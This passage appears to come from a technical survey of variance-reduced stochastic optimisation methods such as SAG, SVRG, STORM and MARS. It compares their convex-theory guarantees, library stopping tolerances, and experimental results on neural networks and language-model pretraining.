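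A single pass of SGD may still not be enough. Schmidt and colleagues quote Srebro and Sridharan's observation that "for almost all actual data, the ERM *is* better", although theory did not explain why. More passes can therefore be worthwhile until the parameters are close to w_ERM, after which they may achieve little.

### Whether the test loss rises

None of the four groups reports that overfitting made the test loss or test error rise during training. Babanezhad and colleagues saw one failure on covertype, when they sampled examples in proportion to each example's loss at the snapshot, but the training loss seemed to diverge too, so this was a failure of optimisation. Among the convex experiments discussed earlier, only Chen, Jin and Yu's simulation with Nesterov's method showed overfitting.

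The absence of a rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the four groups measured only held-out error rates, which can stay level while the logistic loss rises. Many runs were also short, and with small lambda the weights may still be growing after 30 passes.

### Regularisation, scaling and sample size

Schmidt and colleagues describe lambda = 1/n as among the smallest values typically used, which makes their problems about as ill-conditioned as such problems get. Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang say that values of this order often perform well in practice. Johnson and Zhang use values from 0.2/n on the news stories to 50/n on CIFAR-10.

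The difficulty of a problem with lambda = 1/n depends on the scale of the features. If every feature vector has length 1, kappa is 1 + n/4, and SAG is guaranteed to gain one decimal digit of accuracy every 18 passes. In the quantum data, each feature has variance one, and a few extreme examples raise L to about 2,270, although the average across examples is about 18. If only the regulariser supplies curvature, kappa is about 2,270n. The SAG guarantee is then one digit every 84,000 passes, and the stability bound on the generalisation gap is about 18,000.

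Schmidt and colleagues ran SAG for 50 passes on nine data sets, including quantum. It kept reducing the training loss steadily after SGD had almost stopped improving. On most of the data sets, even L-BFGS, a full-gradient method that estimates curvature from earlier gradients, still had a higher training loss than SAG at the end. Schmidt and colleagues did not record test loss in these experiments.

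Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang varied lambda and measured test error. When lambda was large, SGD could beat SDCA on the training loss in the first few passes, but SDCA soon caught up. Smoothing the hinge loss sped up convergence more when lambda was small. It also usually lowered the test error, although the plain hinge loss approximates the number of mistakes more closely. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Coordinate Method for Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) covers a wider range of lambda, from 0.001 down to 0.000001, on synthetic data, but plots only the optimisation error.

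### Limits of the comparisons

All four sets of experiments include covertype and news stories from RCV1, so they are not independent. They also use only linear predictors, so they cannot test the bounded worst-case constructions for general convex losses.

The algorithms in the experiments also differ from those in the theorems. Le Roux and colleagues used a step size of 2/(L + n lambda) for SAG, which is up to 32 times the 1/(16L) used in the later convergence theorem. Such choices make it hard to tell how much of a method's advantage comes from variance reduction rather than a well-chosen step size.

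In comments published by NeurIPS, a reviewer of the SVRG paper called held-out error the benchmark of interest and pointed out that the best lambda may depend on the algorithm and the number of passes. Stopping SGD early can act as regularisation, so SGD might do best with a smaller lambda than a method that runs to convergence. An experiment that uses the same lambda for every method shows which one solves a given training problem fastest, but another method might give the best classifier if lambda were tuned for each one.

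### Solvers in software

People who use these methods through a software library often rely on its default stopping rule. The Python library scikit-learn offers SAG and SAGA for logistic regression, with a default tolerance of 0.0001 according to its current documentation page, *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*. It also offers a dual solver through LIBLINEAR, a library for linear classifiers, but recommends the primal version when there are more examples than features. The development version of scikit-learn marks the dual option as deprecated from version 1.10, with removal planned for 1.12. LIBLINEAR has long offered dual logistic regression, and Debian's *README* for a newer version of LIBLINEAR still lists it.

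The same tolerance means different things in different solvers. The table combines scikit-learn's rules with the defaults in Debian's *README* for an older version of LIBLINEAR.

| Solver | Default tolerance | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| SAG and SAGA in scikit-learn | 0.0001 | largest change in any weight over a pass, relative to the largest weight |
| L-BFGS in scikit-learn | 0.0001 | largest component of the gradient |
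| Primal logistic regression in LIBLINEAR | 0.01 | length of the gradient relative to the start, adjusted for class sizes |
| Dual logistic regression in LIBLINEAR | 0.1 | largest violation of the dual optimality conditions |

For linear predictors, the theory requires an optimisation error of order 1/n, which is 0.00001 in the running example. None of these rules measures that error directly.

When a pass of SAG or SAGA changes the weights only slightly, the weights may be accurate or progress may be slow. If each pass reduces the distance to w_ERM by 20 per cent, a relative change of 0.0001 leaves a distance of about 0.0004. If each pass reduces it by only 0.1 per cent, the same change leaves a distance of about 0.1. A copy of the scikit-learn code on Farmonaut shows that the library's SAG solver uses a step size of 1/L, 16 times the theoretical value, which should make slow progress less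 common.

The L-BFGS rule, also described in the documentation of the privacy library diffprivlib, does bound the optimisation error. With 100 features and an objective averaged over the examples, strong convexity limits this error to 0.00005 in the running example, five times the target. However, an earlier version of scikit-learn lists a regularisation default of C = 1, which corresponds to lambda = 1/n. For n = 100,000, the bound rises to 0.05.

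The primal LIBLINEAR rule is looser. With two classes of equal size, it requires the gradient to shrink to 0.5 per cent of its initial length. In the running example, this guarantees only that the optimisation error falls to a quarter of its initial value, though it may be far smaller.

For the dual solver, the violation is the difference between an example's score and the score that corresponds to its stored alpha_i. The logistic loss has curvature at most 1/4, so if no difference exceeds 0.1, the duality gap is at most 0.1²/8 = 0.00125 for any lambda. This bound is 125 times the target of 1/n for n = 100,000. Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang used a much stricter rule in their test-error experiments, stopping when the duality gap fell below 0.00001. That threshold is about a third of 1/n for the physics abstracts, but eight times 1/n for the news stories.

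## Experiments on neural networks

The training loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the linear convergence theorems for SAG, SVRG and SDCA do not apply. For smooth non-convex losses, theory guarantees only that an algorithm finds parameters where the gradient is small. According to *Adaptive Variance Reduction across Smoothness and Noise Conditions* (2026), the expected length of the gradient after T steps is of order T^(−1/4) for SGD and, up to logarithmic factors, T^(−1/3) for STORM, a variance-reduced method. Ignoring constants, reaching a length of 0.01 therefore takes about 100 million steps with SGD and one million with STORM. But a small gradient does not guarantee a low training loss, let alone a low test loss.

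### Losses that change between visits

SVRG's correction compares the gradients of one function f_i at two points. *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* (Defazio and Bottou, 2018) points out that three common training techniques can change the function between the two evaluations.

Data augmentation randomly alters each image every time it is used in training. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Defazio and Bottou padded each image by four pixels on every side, cropped a random 32 × 32 square and flipped it at random. This gives 162 versions of each image, so the objective is an average of 8.1 million functions, and an exact full gradient would take 162 passes. If the snapshot pass uses one version of an image and a later step uses another, the two gradients differ even when the parameters have not changed. Defazio and Bottou therefore reused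 each image's version from the snapshot pass until the next snapshot. The variance of the corrected gradient then started each pass at zero, whereas without this fix it was positive from the start and higher throughout.

Dropout causes a similar problem, because it sets a random fraction of the network's internal values, usually half, to zero at each step. Storing a random seed for each example would allow the same pattern to be used at both points. Defazio and Bottou did not need this fix, since the modern networks they studied gain little from dropout.

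Batch normalisation rescales the internal values using their mean and variance over the current mini-batch, the group of examples that a step uses. The loss on one image then depends on which other images are in its batch, so the training risk is no longer a sum of fixed functions of single examples. The software also keeps running averages of these statistics for use at test time. SVRG's extra evaluations at the snapshot mix statistics from old parameters into these averages, and a naive implementation diverges. Saving the averages before each snapshot evaluation and restoring them afterwards fixes this problem, but the training risk is still not a sum of fixed functions of single examples.

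### Variance that rises instead of falling

With these fixes in place, Defazio and Bottou divided the variance of SVRG's gradient by that of the ordinary mini-batch gradient. If the gradients at the current parameters and at the snapshot have equal variance and correlation r, the control variate formula gives a ratio of 2(1 − r), so the correction increases the variance whenever r is below 1/2. They required a ratio below 1/3, which corresponds to r above 5/6, because SVRG computes about three gradients for every one that SGD computes.

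The experiments used four networks trained on CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 images and one snapshot per pass. The table covers training before pass 150, when the step size was first cut.

| Network | Parameters | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 62,000 | about 1/4 to 1/2 |
| ResNet-18, scaled down | 69,000 | below 1 for part of each pass, early in training |
| DenseNet-40-36 | 1.5 million | above 1 for most of each pass |
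| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | above 1 for most of each pass |

For the two large networks, the ratio was already about 1/2 after 2 per cent of a pass, and between passes 10 and 150 it exceeded 1 by 11 per cent of the way through a pass. Taking snapshots often enough to prevent this would have made SVRG require about ten times as much computation as SGD. The small ResNet benefited less than a LeNet of nearly the same size, so the benefit does not depend only on the number of parameters.

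Defazio and Bottou also measured how fast the gradient changed with distance from the snapshot. The rate was similar for LeNet and DenseNet, but DenseNet's parameters moved away from the snapshot much faster, so its correction went out of date sooner.

The test errors fit these measurements. SVRG was slightly faster than SGD on LeNet, but slightly slower on DenseNet and on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These comparisons count passes over the data and ignore SVRG's extra gradients. A streaming version of SVRG did worst in every comparison. Switching from SGD to SVRG late in training did not improve the test accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. SVRG's earlier successes on neural networks mostly involved small networks and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Defazio and Bottou consider unrepresentative of harder problems.

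### Scaling down the correction

Later methods use weaker or coarser corrections. In *Variance Reduction in Deep Learning*, Tondji, Kashubin and Cisse (2021) keep one running average of gradients per class or augmentation type, instead of one stored gradient per example. For strongly convex losses, they prove that this removes the noise from differences between groups but not the noise within each group. They report faster convergence on CIFAR and ImageNet, and sometimes better generalisation.

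Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, keep the SVRG snapshot s but multiply the correction by a coefficient alpha:

∇f_i(w) − alpha(∇f_i(s) − ∇R_n(s)).

This direction is unbiased for every alpha. With equal variances, the best alpha is the correlation r, which gives a variance ratio of 1 − r². On CIFAR-10, the best alpha stayed near 1 for logistic regression but fell to about 0.6 for a two-layer network and 0.4 for a four-layer one. At r = 0.4, the full correction raises the variance by 20 per cent, while the best scaled correction lowers it by 16 per cent. Scaling prevents most of the harm, but getting the ratio below 1/3 still requires a correlation of about 0.82.

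Finding the best alpha at every step takes too much computation for large networks, so the practical version, alpha-SVRG, lowers alpha linearly to zero during training. Yin and colleagues combined alpha-SVRG with AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients. They trained six networks for 300 passes over ImageNet. Four have 5 to 19 million parameters, and the other two have 86 and 89 million.

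| Network | Training loss: AdamW | With SVRG | With alpha-SVRG | Validation accuracy (%): AdamW | With SVRG | With alpha-SVRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-F | 3.487 | 3.505 | 3.467 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| ViT-T | 3.443 | 3.431 | 3.415 | 73.9 | 74.3 | 74.2 |
| Swin-F | 3.427 | 3.389 | 3.392 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| Mixer-S | 3.149 | 3.172 | 3.097 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 76.1 |
| ViT-B | 2.817 | 3.309 | 2.806 | 81.6 | 78.0 | 81.6 |
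| ConvNeXt-B | 2.644 | 3.113 | 2.642 | 83.7 | 80.8 | 83.1 |

Alpha-SVRG lowered the training loss of all six networks compared with AdamW alone, but it improved accuracy for only three and reduced it for two. The result for ConvNeXt-F is hard to interpret because alpha-SVRG used twice the baseline's step size on that network. Yin and colleagues suggest that larger models may need a different amount of regularisation to benefit from the lower training loss.

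The gains on held-out data were larger on eight smaller image collections. With a starting alpha of 0.5, the training loss of ConvNeXt-F fell on all eight, and its accuracy rose on six. On a set of pet photographs, accuracy rose from 72.8 to 77.8 per cent. The main results look slightly better than this because the best loss and the best accuracy sometimes come from runs with different starting values of alpha.

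Yin and colleagues estimate that alpha-SVRG needs about twice the computation of AdamW, but they do not compare the two with equal computation. Alpha-SVRG also did worse than AdamW with small batches. Using its correction for only the first tenth of training avoids most of the extra computation. On a collection of flower photographs, this raised accuracy from 80.8 to 83.6 per cent. Using the correction throughout training gave a lower training loss, but accuracy reached only 82.6 per cent.

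### MARS and language models

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, observe that language-model training now rarely uses data augmentation, dropout or batch normalisation. Their method builds on STORM, which estimates the gradient by

m_t = ∇f_t(w_t) + beta(m_{t−1} − ∇f_t(w_{t−1})),

where f_t is the loss on batch t. This is the ROOT-SGD estimate with a constant beta instead of (t − 1)/t. It needs neither a full gradient nor a fixed training set.

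Apart from a limit on the length of the gradient estimate, MARS uses

m_t = beta m_{t−1} + (1 − beta)∇f_t(w_t) + gamma beta(∇f_t(w_t) − ∇f_t(w_{t−1})).

Setting gamma = 1 gives STORM, and gamma = 0 gives ordinary momentum, a running average of past gradients. The best value in the MARS tests was only 0.025. MARS then passes m_t to an existing optimiser such as AdamW.

Their default version avoids a second gradient computation by replacing ∇f_t(w_{t−1}) with ∇f_{t−1}(w_{t−1}), which the algorithm already has. The two gradients in the last term then come from different batches, so their noise no longer cancels. The method becomes momentum with more weight on the newest gradient, about 1.5 times the usual weight for beta = 0.95. Their main experiments used this version, so the gains cannot come from the noise cancellation that makes SVRG work. The exact version did slightly better in separate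 tests.

Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 language models with 125, 355 and 770 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. MARS had lower training and validation losses than AdamW at every size. For the largest model, the best validation loss was 2.511 with MARS and 2.568 with AdamW, so the MARS model gave the correct next token about 6 per cent more probability on (geometric) average. MARS reached a given loss after 28 billion tokens, while AdamW needed 50 billion. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, was 44.6 per cent with MARS and 41.7 per cent with AdamW.

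Independent comparisons found smaller gains. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimisers separately on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that tuning only the learning rate of a widely used AdamW recipe could double its speed. MARS and similar methods still needed fewer tokens than a well-tuned AdamW to reach a given validation loss in nearly all settings, but the average speed-up was less than 1.2 times. They did not test MARS on the largest model.

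Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ranked MARS second of the methods they tried on a 720-million-parameter model trained with batches of a million tokens, well ahead of AdamW. MARS performed poorly on a 124-million-parameter model trained with batches of 16,000 tokens.

Muon, an optimiser that transforms the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole, beat MARS in the first study and lost to it in the second. Wen and colleagues suggest that the smaller batches in the other study favoured MARS, since variance reduction should help most when gradients are noisy. But Semenov and colleagues found that MARS improved with larger batches, so differences in tuning seem a more likely explanation.

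*MARS-M* (2025) combines the MARS correction with Muon and reports steady improvements over Moonlight, a version of Muon, in loss and on downstream tasks. According to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Adam-style optimisers such as AdamW were still the most common choice for training large language models in July 2026.

### Training loss as evidence about new data

Wen and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-parameter model on at most 193 billion tokens, less than 5 per cent of the 4.1 trillion available. Semenov and colleagues trained their 720-million-parameter model on at most about half of a 100-billion-token data set. In such runs, nearly every batch is new to the model, so the expected loss on it before the update is the population risk R(w_t), as in a single pass of SGD. This does not require convexity. The training curve therefore estimates the population risk throughout the run,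 and an optimiser that lowers the training loss faster also lowers the population risk faster. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that training and evaluation losses followed roughly the same trend for all their optimisers.

The argument applies only to the loss on each batch before the model trains on it. The final model may do better on early batches than on new text, because it has trained on them. Duplicate documents also weaken the argument, since a new batch may contain text from earlier ones.

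The population here is the mixture of text used for training, so a lower loss need not mean better results on other tasks. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, Muon and a variant of AdamW with Nesterov momentum both had lower validation losses than AdamW. But they averaged 67.0 and 66.7 per cent on ten language tasks, compared with 67.2 per cent for AdamW.

When data repeat, the training loss can also fall because the model memorises examples, so measuring performance on new text requires a separate validation set. Yuan and colleagues' main experiments drew 50 billion tokens from a data set of 9 billion, the equivalent of more than five passes. Their evidence about new text therefore comes from the validation loss, which MARS lowered.

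Yin and colleagues repeated the data far more often in their image experiments. Augmentation makes each repetition slightly different, but it does not make the images independent new examples. Of the six ImageNet networks, Mixer-S had the largest drop in training loss with alpha-SVRG, from 3.149 to 3.097, yet its validation accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.
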